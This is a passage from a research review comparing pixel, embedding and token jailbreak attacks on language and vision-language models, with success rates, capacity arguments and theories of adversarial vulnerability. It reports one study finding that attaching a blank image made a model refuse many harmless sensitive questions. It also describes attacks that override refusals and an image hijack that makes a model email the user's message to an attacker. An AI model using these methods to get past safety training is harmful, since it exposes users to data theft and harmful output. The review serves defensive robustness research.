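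The paper's introduction, however, puts the two attacks "within a factor of 2". The difference probably comes from how one averages the three token experiments, which gave multipliers of 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120 with errors of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. The usual method, which gives the most precise estimate the most weight, yields a multiplier of 0.093, a resistance of 10.7 and a ratio of 2.0. Weighting by the squared errors, as the paper literally describes, favours the least precise estimate and yields the published multiplier of 0.12 and the ratio of 2.6. A constant multiplier fits the token data poorly either way, because 0.085 and 0.120 differ by much more than their errors, so the comparison can't be more exact than "two to three times".

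Fort concludes that converting text into tokens protects a model by shrinking the set of inputs an attacker can choose from. On that view, images are dangerous because they reach the language model as vectors, which bypasses this protection.

### Later measurements on larger models

Fort's models were small even for 2023; the largest had 2.8 billion parameters. Two later studies ran nearly the same experiment on newer models, but to find out how much text one vector can store.

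Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one trainable vector before a text, froze the model, and optimised the vector until the model reproduced the text with at least 99% of tokens correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 792 tokens of random words or 1,568 tokens from books. Books are easier because the model can guess much of the text without the vector. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by similar amounts for both kinds of text, about 4,500 bits for random words and 4,900 for books. The limit on a vector's control is therefore a number of bits, as Fort's theory requires. They also found that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors, and confirmed the unexpected result that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model held less text than the 1.4-billion one.

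A 99% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) repeated the test with 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The model predicted 99.96% of the text when it received the correct earlier tokens at every step, but when it wrote the text unaided, only 40% of the tokens were right on average, because one early mistake throws off everything after it. The paper then lengthened the text one token at a time and required a perfect copy at each stage. One vector still produced 1,438 tokens on average, so the high capacity holds up under the stricter test.

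These results give a better estimate of how much output a picture can determine than the count of pixel values does. If one vector can determine between 1,100 bits of output, as in Pythia-1.4B, and 4,500, as in Llama-3.1-8B, then the 32 vectors that MiniGPT-4 makes from a picture could determine roughly 35,000 to 145,000 bits. A text of 32 words can determine at most the 425 bits it contains. The estimate for pictures is too high, because a pixel attacker can only set the vectors indirectly, through the encoder and the adapter, but the gap is wide enough to leave a lot of room for error.

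The later studies give less support to the idea of a constant resistance. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have embeddings of 2,048 dimensions, so an attacker controls the same number of bits per vector in each. Kuratov and colleagues could store 139 tokens of random words in a vector for Pythia, close to Fort's 128, and 316 in a vector for Llama. Fort's formula gives a resistance of about 15 for Pythia and about 6 for Llama. Kuratov and colleagues think newer models make more use of their input vectors because of better pre-training.

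Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained each shortened model, and measured how many tokens an attacker could control with one input vector. The number was 119 with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with the full 36-layer model. The attacker's control grew more than sixfold even though the vector had the same number of bits in every case. The size of the input limits how much an attacker can control, but how close an attack comes to that limit depends on the network.

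### Embedding attacks on aligned models

None of these experiments involved a refusal, since the targets were random tokens or ordinary books. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) attacked the embeddings of an aligned text-only model, Llama-2-7b-chat. They used the same signed gradient descent as pixel attackers, but without the projection step, because they set no limit on how far the vectors could move. The model began an affirmative reply to every request in Zou and colleagues' set of harmful behaviours. Some replies then degenerated into repetitions of a single phrase, so counting every affirmative opening as a success was lenient.

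The follow-up, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), used a stricter test. It appended optimised vectors to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had a separate model judge whether the replies were harmful. The embedding attack succeeded on all requests for Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and two models trained to withstand attacks, in 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average. It also succeeded on all requests for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model. Four text attacks on the same models took about 200 to 2,200 seconds.

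One of those text attacks also reached 100% on the three ordinary models. It relies on a handwritten template for each model, and it took about 2,000 seconds. Words that break these models evidently exist, but finding them takes over a thousand times as long as the pixel attack.

The perfect scores need some qualification because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's reply at 20 points during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, they report a case in which prompting the model repeatedly in this way raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025), by a different group, used an embedding attack as a baseline and found lower success rates, between 41.92% and 89.23% depending on the model. The attack was still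 the fastest method in that comparison, at 1.19 minutes on average.

These attacks use no image, image encoder or adapter, and they are at least as easy as pixel attacks. So the attacker's ability to set the vectors that the language model receives is enough to explain why pixel attacks are easy, without a special defect in how vision-language models handle images, such as an adapter trained without refusals in mind.

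We can't tell from embedding attacks whether the size of the input or its continuity makes them easy, because replacing a token with a free vector changes both. An embedding in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and can move smoothly in any direction. Schwinn and colleagues found that rounding the finished vectors to the nearest tokens makes the attack fail. Both explanations predict this, because rounding cuts each vector from 65,536 bits to about 15 and also moves it a long way. The changes can even be very small. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), the altered vectors of a request still rounded to exactly the original words, yet the attack overcame refusals in four aligned models.

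In the earlier version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, controlling a single vector was enough to get past refusals on 99.4% of requests for Vicuna and on all requests for the other models, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Adding vectors broke Llama-2's refusals sooner but made little difference for the other models. When one set of vectors had to work for many requests at once, adding vectors lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 87.1% to 71.2%. The amount of random text an attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of vectors they control, but one vector is usually enough to break a refusal.

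### Too small or too hard to search

Fort's comparison seems to imply that token attacks are weak because each token holds few bits. On Pythia-70m, a string of 32 tokens holds 500 bits and, at 8 input tokens for each output token, lets an attacker dictate about four tokens. The same 500 bits amount to 31 of the 512 numbers in one embedding. If the scaling law holds for so small a fraction, an attacker who controls only those numbers could dictate one or two tokens, slightly worse than the token attack.

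The two attacks achieved similar control per bit, but Fort's token search took far more computation per bit. It tested every token in the vocabulary at 33 positions, about 1.7 million trials, to dictate four tokens. The embedding attack dictated 24 tokens after at most 300 gradient steps. The token search was also greedy, so it may have missed shorter strings that would have worked.

A counting argument limits how much a better search could gain. An attacker who controls *a* tokens can type $V^a$ different strings, which lead to at most $V^a$ different replies. No search can therefore reliably dictate more than one arbitrary output token per input token. Fort's search needed 8.3 input tokens per output token, so a perfect search would improve on it by a factor of 8.3 at most. The remaining factor of 24 in the 200-fold gap exists because a token has so few possible values. Input size is therefore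 the larger part of the explanation for dictating arbitrary text, the task Fort studied.

Breaking a refusal takes much less control. In the earlier example, the model gives a three-token opening a loss of 7.1, and making that opening nearly certain takes about 10 bits of control. A text of 32 words holds 425 bits, which would yield about 51 bits of control at Fort's resistance of 8.3. The calculation is rough, because it borrows the resistance of a small model with no safety training, and a well-trained model may give a compliant opening a far lower probability. Still, the strings that Zou and colleagues found show that a short text can give enough control in practice. When a token attack fails to break a refusal, the search probably missed strings that would have worked.

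Size can still make the search easier, because an attacker with more control than the task needs has more solutions to find. When Tarasov and colleagues optimised a vector for the same text with different step sizes, the runs ended at nearly perpendicular vectors that worked equally well, so working vectors are spread widely through the space. The region around each one shrank as the text grew longer and used up more of the vector's capacity, which made the search harder. An attacker who needs a few dozen bits and controls thousands is far from that limit. Size and continuity both help such an attacker, since the surplus bits make solutions plentiful and the gradient leads to one of them.

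## The explanation from what the model has learned

Continuity and size are properties of the input, while the remaining explanation concerns what the network has learned. Researchers have looked for a weakness in the patterns a network picks up from its training data, in the encoder that turns pictures into vectors, and in refusal training that used only text. These accounts lead to different predictions about what happens if developers change the training but the attacker keeps the same pixels.

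### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Image classifiers may break because they learn real patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supported this claim with a definition and a series of experiments. By their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the two still tend to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

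$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the condition on the left and fails the one on the right.

Suppose that pictures in class +1 contain a fixed speckle across 10,000 pixels, which makes some pixels 0.01 brighter and the rest 0.01 darker on a scale from 0 to 1. Pictures in class −1 contain the reverse speckle. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel hides the pattern from people. But a classifier can average all 10,000 pixels, flipping the sign of those that the class +1 speckle darkens. This reduces the noise to 0.001 and leaves the signal at 0.01, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker can reverse the speckle, and therefore the classifier's answer, by changing each pixel by 0.02, or about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale.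 Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from relying on such a pattern.

To show that real photographs contain patterns like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with wrong labels. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a new class, used a trained classifier's gradient to alter the pixels slightly until the classifier chose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

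| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the alterations were meaningless, the CIFAR-10 classifiers should have scored about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence against this. Under the fixed rule, all dogs might receive the label "cat", so a classifier that learned from visible shapes would get every ordinary dog wrong. The classifier trained under this rule still reached 43.7%, so the alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. For a weakness to reflect the model's concepts, the model must use the same pattern on ordinary inputs, and this result meets that requirement, at least for classifiers.

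Ilyas and colleagues also tested the effect of changing what a classifier learns while still giving it pixels as input. They took a classifier trained on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training, and built a dataset that kept only the patterns it relied on. Ordinary training on that dataset produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack. They also used their theory to explain transfer. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

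### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two early replies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that their experiment establishes one cause without excluding others. Gabriel Goh found that visible, robust content leaking into the randomly relabelled set through the alterations could account for a small amount of the accuracy. This objection is weaker for the fixed-rule set, where visible content points to the wrong class.

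*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. The image encoders in vision-language models usually learn from captions instead. A pattern that helps a network sort photographs into ten classes may not help it match photographs to sentences, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

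### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to patterns in the data. A more recent explanation is that it comes from the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer with d dimensions can have only d perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent many more features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

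Overlap causes interference. If a layer's activation is a sum of features, each with strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, then a reading of feature j gives

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The sum on the right stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions might give 100 features a dimension each and fit in one more, which overlaps with each of the others by 0.1. If the attacker can change each feature's strength by at most 0.1, changing the extra feature directly raises its reading by at most 0.1. Changing the other hundred by 0.1 each raises it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, ten times as much, even though what the extra feature represents hasn't changed.

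Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks where they could control the overlap. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. A narrow middle layer forced the classes to share directions. The rule was simple enough that they could recompute the correct answer after each attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. They used the overlaps to predict the most effective change to the input, and gradient-based attacks found nearly the same change (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

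They then widened the middle layer until every class had its own dimension. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded, at any size of change they tried. The inputs were still continuous and the attacker still had exact gradients, so in this case continuity did not help the attacker without a learned weakness to exploit.

The overlaps also explained why attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

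The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network, and measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the stronger correlation comes from a poor classifier. They also found a strong correlation without a narrow layer when heavy regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, made the network use few dimensions. These correlations help explain how attacks work, but they don't measure how much harder a network with less overlap would be to attack. Stevinson and colleagues conclude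 that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. On ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody knows how to vary superposition directly in a network of that kind. They estimated superposition from how accurately a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, could reconstruct the network's activations. Adversarially trained versions were easier to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features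 than ordinary ones, 351 compared with 126 in the last part of the network.

Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. In their view, the altered pictures taught the new classifier something because an attack activates a mixture of features that are useful on ordinary pictures. Stevinson and colleagues add that natural data would not produce this mixture.

If superposition is the cause, a network with more room for its features should be harder to attack through the same pixels.

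### The image encoder

Most of this evidence concerns networks that classify images. A vision-language model usually contains a related network, the image encoder, and text never passes through it. A weakness in the encoder could therefore make images easier to attack than text.

Many encoders learn from pictures and captions together, with a second encoder for the text. Training pulls the vector for a picture towards the vector for its caption, so that both kinds of input share one space. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, tested how far that sharing can be trusted. They started with a photograph x₀ and an unrelated text t, and used gradient descent on the pixels to minimise

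$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_I(x_0 + \Delta x) - f_T(t) \rVert^2$$

where f_I is the image encoder and f_T the text encoder. They did this mainly with ImageBind, a model that places several kinds of input in a space of 1,024 dimensions, for 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens. They counted a match as successful if ImageBind then classified the photograph as the chosen comment. Every match succeeded, and the changes were too small to notice. In another demonstration, pictures of a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel all came out as a "speed limit 70" sign.

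An encoder that compresses 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers must place many pictures at almost the same point. That alone doesn't explain why, for every photograph and text Salman and colleagues tried, a picture with the text's embedding lay so close to the original photograph. Training teaches an encoder to place a photograph of a strawberry near the word "strawberry", but not to keep everything else away. Salman and colleagues also found that their altered pictures were much more sensitive to random noise than ordinary ones, and they use this difference to detect them. The matches therefore seem to occupy small pockets, much like those that Szegedy and colleagues described for classifiers.

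This result is weaker evidence about chat models. ImageBind compares inputs using a single summary vector for each, while MiniGPT-4's language model receives 32 vectors after an adapter has converted them. The vector that a caption encoder gives a phrase also differs from the embeddings that a language model looks up when someone types it. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) did attack chat models using only the image encoder, but its attacks were more successful when they matched the embedding of another picture than when they matched that of a text. The shared embedding space evidently does not fully align images with text.

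If the encoder is the weak point, replacing it with a robust one, whose output stays stable under slight pixel changes, should make small pixel attacks much harder even if the language model stays the same.

### Refusals learned from text alone

A language model may have learned to refuse harmful requests only when they arrive as text. The frozen Vicuna inside MiniGPT-4 is an example. The weakness would then come from a gap in training, and the model's visual concepts could still be good. Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that an ordinary, unoptimised picture should sometimes be enough to weaken refusals.

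Some benchmarks seem to confirm this. In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025), attaching a meme to a harmful instruction lowered the refusal rate of almost every model tested, though the models were somewhat more careful in longer conversations. *Text2VLM* (2025), which adapts harmful text-only prompts for vision-language models, also found fewer refusals in the multimodal version, especially for medical requests. But memes carry meaning, and adapting a prompt may change more than its format. A fair test would keep the wording of the request fixed and attach an unrelated picture.

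Two studies did this. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, once without a picture and once with an ordinary, unrelated photograph. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank canvas to every request. The figures below give the percentage of harmful requests that a judge model marked as successful. The two studies used different requests and different judges, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

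| Model | Attached picture | No picture | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | photograph | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | photograph | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | photograph | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | photograph | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | photograph | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | blank canvas | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | blank canvas | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | blank canvas | 6 | 1 |
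| Gemini 2.5 Flash | blank canvas | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | blank canvas | 4 | 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | blank canvas | 5 | 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | blank canvas | 48 | 81 |

Only Pixtral-12B became much more compliant, and it already answered nearly half the requests without a picture. Zhang and colleagues found a rise of 39 points in one other open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they had picked as a likely case because an earlier study reported that a blank image raised its compliance by 28 points. The gap therefore exists in some models that accept pictures, but not in all of them.

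In several models the picture had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues asked 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as privacy or self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 9% of them without a picture, and adding a blank canvas raised that rate by 52 percentage points. Across three generations of one family of open models, the canvas raised refusals by 8, then 1, then 28 points. Safety training may have taught the latest model to refuse more often when anything is attached, though Zhang and colleagues could not separate its effect from other changes between releases. Even the canvas's color made a difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which refused 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one.

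Refusal training may still leave a narrower gap for requests that appear inside an image. Chen and colleagues tested FigStep, a published method that presents the harmful request as an image of text and uses no gradients. It succeeded on 73% of requests to GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, compared with 8.6% when the same requests came as plain text. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 29% and 6.7%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1% or fewer. Some models evidently learned to refuse harmful requests in text but not in images, while others learned to refuse both.

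If the gap in coverage makes pixel attacks easy, training a model to refuse when pictures are present should remove most of their advantage over token attacks. If the gap explains only why ordinary pictures work, the same training would stop attacks that use them but leave optimised pictures nearly as effective.

### Why one channel would be easier than the other

People who attribute the difference to the input channel can accept much of this and still object that it doesn't explain the difference. Non-robust features and superposition may explain why some inputs break a model. But a vision-language model sends words and pictures through the same language model, with the same overlapping features, and both kinds of input can break it. A weakness that both channels share can't by itself make one of them easier to attack. Pictures do have an advantage in the speckle example, because a string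 of 32 tokens is too short to hold a faint pattern spread over 10,000 values, but that advantage comes from the size of the input.

The encoder and the gap in refusal training are better candidates, since they affect only pictures. But the embedding attacks by Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on text-only models, which have neither weakness. One could widen the coverage account to say that refusal training covered only the embeddings of real tokens. But that version is hard to distinguish from the continuous-input explanation it was meant to replace, because the attacker still succeeds by using vectors that match no token.

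A good reply in favor of the learning explanation is that even an easy search can succeed only if there is something to find. The networks that Stevinson and colleagues gave enough room were impossible to break by this method, even with continuous inputs and perfect gradients. What a model has learned probably also affects how large a change an attack needs within a single channel, since LLaVA broke under much smaller changes than the other models that Carlini and colleagues attacked. So a comparison between pictures and text means little unless both attacks target the same weights.

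## Pixel attacks and token attacks compared on the same models

Carlini and colleagues (2023), Qi and colleagues (2023), and Bailey, Ong and colleagues in *Image Hijacks* (2024) each attacked a language model through both images and text. *Image Hijacks* covered a wider range of targets than the other two. Pixel attacks succeeded more often in most of these comparisons, by margins ranging from almost nothing to 100 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the comparisons.

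### Toxic phrases on Vicuna

Carlini and colleagues gave the attacker a toxic phrase of one to three tokens and a harmless conversation from a public collection of chats. The attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the model's next reply. An attacker using text could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question, but could not change the marker that tells the model to start its reply. This made the task harder than in earlier tests of the same search methods, which let the attacker control the text right up to the reply. The table gives success rates in percent.

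| Model | Safety training | ARCA, tokens before question | ARCA, tokens after question | GBDA, tokens before question | GBDA, tokens after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA | no | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | yes | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The pixel attack used the same phrases and conversations as the text attack, started from random noise and could change the picture without limit. It succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, which feeds visual information into the language model's internal layers instead of its input. MiniGPT-4 contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the closest comparison is between the pixel attack's 100% success rate on MiniGPT-4 and the text attack's 8% on Vicuna.

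The last two rows compare LLaMA with Vicuna, which is LLaMA after further training. With the tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, although the vocabulary, the number of tokens and the search method were the same. Most of the failure on Vicuna in that column therefore comes from what it learned in the further training rather than from the discreteness of text. The same training did not protect Vicuna against pictures. With the tokens before the question, ARCA did badly on both models, which safety training can't explain.

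The 8% mostly measures how well researchers could search text in mid-2023. The token attacks were at a disadvantage because they used ARCA and GBDA, weak search methods that missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2. The budgets were fairer, at least for MiniGPT-4, since 30 tokens is close to the 32 vectors it makes from a picture. The scoring was lenient, since it counted a few replies in which Vicuna used the phrase and then took it back, but the same rule applied to both attacks.

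### The same loss on the same sentences

Qi and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. They replaced the 32 vectors that MiniGPT-4 receives from an image with 32 text tokens, which didn't have to make sense. The token attack minimised the same loss as the pixel attack, on the same 66 sentences and for the same 5,000 iterations. It took 12 times as much computation, and its loss stayed above that of a pixel attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

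They then tested whether a lower loss meant more harmful replies. They paired each attack with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each and judged the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture, no attack | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
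| Pixel attack, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Pixel attack, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Pixel attack, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Pixel attack, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Token attack, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

On identity attacks, the tokens did nearly as well as the most restricted picture, and on disinformation they did ten points better. They failed on violence and crime, where they made the model give harmful replies half as often as it did with an ordinary picture and no attack. The 66 sentences used to optimise the attacks contained nothing about violence or disinformation. The picture attacks still transferred to both topics, while the token attack transferred only to disinformation.

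These figures are less precise than they look, for two reasons. The row without an attack used a photograph, while the token attack used no picture. A picture can raise or lower a model's refusals by itself, so part of the drop on violence may come from removing the picture. Also, the percentages in the last column are all multiples of one thirtieth, which at ten replies per instruction implies that the column rests on only three instructions.

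The gap was smaller in a larger automated test. Qi and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 to continue 1,225 pieces of text that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the results with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. The share of continuations with at least one kind of toxicity was 34.8% with an ordinary picture, 53.6% with changes to the picture limited to 16/255, and 54.8% with the token attack. Pictures with looser limits reached 59.4% to 67.2%. The token attack therefore affected the model about as much as the most restricted picture did, even though its loss was higher, so the loss on 66 sentences is only a rough guide to how the model behaves on other text.

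### Three targets on LLaVA

Bailey and colleagues used GCG, a stronger token search than either of the earlier groups used. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which had heavier safety training than Vicuna. The attacker had to find one image, or one 32-token string, that worked whatever the user typed.

Bailey and colleagues set three targets. The first was to make the model answer every request with one exact sentence. The second was to make it copy the user's message into a command that would email the message to the attacker. They optimised these two attacks on up to 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested the exact-sentence attack on 1,000 new ones. The third target was to make the model comply with harmful requests, which they tested on 100 new requests and scored by hand. For GCG, they left the image input empty and reported the best result from a range of settings.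 The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Exact sentence | Leaked message | Refusal overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture, no attack | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pixel attack, 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pixel attack, 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixel attack, 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| Pixel attack, 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Pixel attack, 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Pixel attack, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
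| GCG, 32 tokens | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

The pixel attack limited to 8/255 beat GCG by 85.5 points on the exact sentence and 73 points on the leaked message, but by only 10 points on refusals. With 100 requests, a 10-point difference is about two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. GCG did better on refusals than the pixel attacks limited to 2/255 and 4/255 and the one with no limit.

Oddly, the unlimited picture did worst among the pictures that worked, at 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the attack fitted its training target too closely. The target was again an agreeing opening, which a model can produce perfectly without going on to answer. If so, the 64% reflects a flaw in the objective and is little evidence of what pictures can do.

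The 13.5% for the exact sentence also understates how well GCG did. Bailey and colleagues required the whole reply to match, and most of GCG's replies contained the sentence followed by some wrong tokens. On average, about 12 edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) were needed to turn a reply into the target. So the 32 tokens usually controlled what the model wrote but not where it stopped. GCG would have scored far higher under Carlini and colleagues' rule, which only required the phrase to appear somewhere in the reply. GCG failed more completely at leaking the user's message. Its replies often included fragments of the email command but didn't copy the message into it correctly, and they were about 94 edits away from the target.

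### How many positions a LLaVA picture fills

Bailey and colleagues gave GCG 32 tokens because, they write, LLaVA converts an image into 32 tokens. That figure is right for MiniGPT-4 but almost certainly wrong for LLaVA.

A LLaVA picture should fill 256 positions in the language model's input, eight times as many as the token attacker had. In experiments where the attacker could change only a square patch of the picture, Bailey and colleagues report that a patch of 60 by 60 pixels covers 7% of the image and one of 160 by 160 covers 51%. Both percentages fit an image of 224 by 224. LLaVA's encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 along each side and 256 in total. LLaVA's adapter is a single matrix that converts the vector for each square separately, so the number stays at 256, whereas MiniGPT-4 condenses the encoder's output into 32 vectors. The comparison on LLaVA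 by Carlini and colleagues has the same problem, since it gave the token attacker only 30 tokens.

This inequality matters most for the first two targets. Fort found that the amount of text an attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of positions attacked, for tokens as well as for free vectors. A 256-token string could therefore in principle control about eight times as much output as a 32-token string, although GCG might not find the best string among so many more candidates. On refusals, 32 tokens were already enough for 82%.

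### Why the gap depends on the target

Pixel attacks have a large advantage over token attacks when the attacker wants an exact output, and a small one when the attacker only wants to prevent a refusal. The simplest explanation is that these goals require different amounts of control. An attacker can usually override a refusal by controlling the first few tokens of the reply, but producing an exact sentence requires controlling every token, including the one that ends the reply. To leak a user's message, the attack must make the model follow a procedure, because the correct output is different for each user.

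Token attacks can succeed even when the target output must be exact. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GCG made Vicuna produce an exact string in 88% of cases, with a separate search for each string. Bailey and colleagues needed one token string that would work on unseen requests, which gives the attacker less control over each case.

Their patch experiments support this reading, because they vary how much input the attacker controls but keep it continuous. The percentages are again success rates.

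| Patch in a fixed place | Share of the picture | Exact sentence | Leaked message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 pixels | 20% | 100 | 92 |
| 80 × 80 pixels | 13% | 100 | 79 |
| 60 × 60 pixels | 7% | 95 | 4 |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 3% | 0 | 0 |

As the patch shrank, leaking a message, the more demanding attack, failed first. At 60 by 60 pixels, the attacker could still dictate a sentence but could hardly ever leak a message. When the patch moved to a random place each time, the attacker needed a 160 by 160 pixel patch to dictate the sentence reliably (98%), and never leaked a message at that size.

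The smallest patch is informative for another reason. It holds about 38,400 bits, or 80 times as many as 32 tokens, and the attacker had exact gradients for every pixel in it. It never produced the sentence, while GCG managed 13.5%. The attack limited to 2/255 had every pixel in the picture and failed too. A continuous input is therefore not enough to make an attack easy. The attacker also has to be able to move the language model's input vectors far enough, and neither the number of pixels nor the number of bits measures that directly. (These failures may also be failures of the search, since nobody has shown that no working patch of 40 by 40 exists.)

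### Pixel attacks without gradients

If pixel attacks are easy because gradients pass smoothly to the pixels, taking the gradient away should hurt them. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, tested an attack of this kind, called ZO-SPSA. It estimates the slope for each pixel value from two measurements of the loss:

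$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h\Delta) - L(x - h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i}$$

Here Δ is a pattern with one random number for each pixel value, and h is a very small constant. The attack compares the loss after adding the pattern to the picture with the loss after subtracting it. Like projected gradient descent, it then keeps only the sign of each estimate, so each step moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that gave the lower loss.

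One such step lowers the loss far less than a gradient step does. If all 150,528 values in a picture matter equally, a random pattern points the right way for about half of them, and choosing the better of the two directions gives, on average, about 310 more right moves than wrong ones. A gradient step gets all 150,528 right. The random step would therefore lower the loss about 0.2% as much, and 50,000 of them would be worth roughly 100 gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 500 gradient steps, so 100 might be enough for an easy target.

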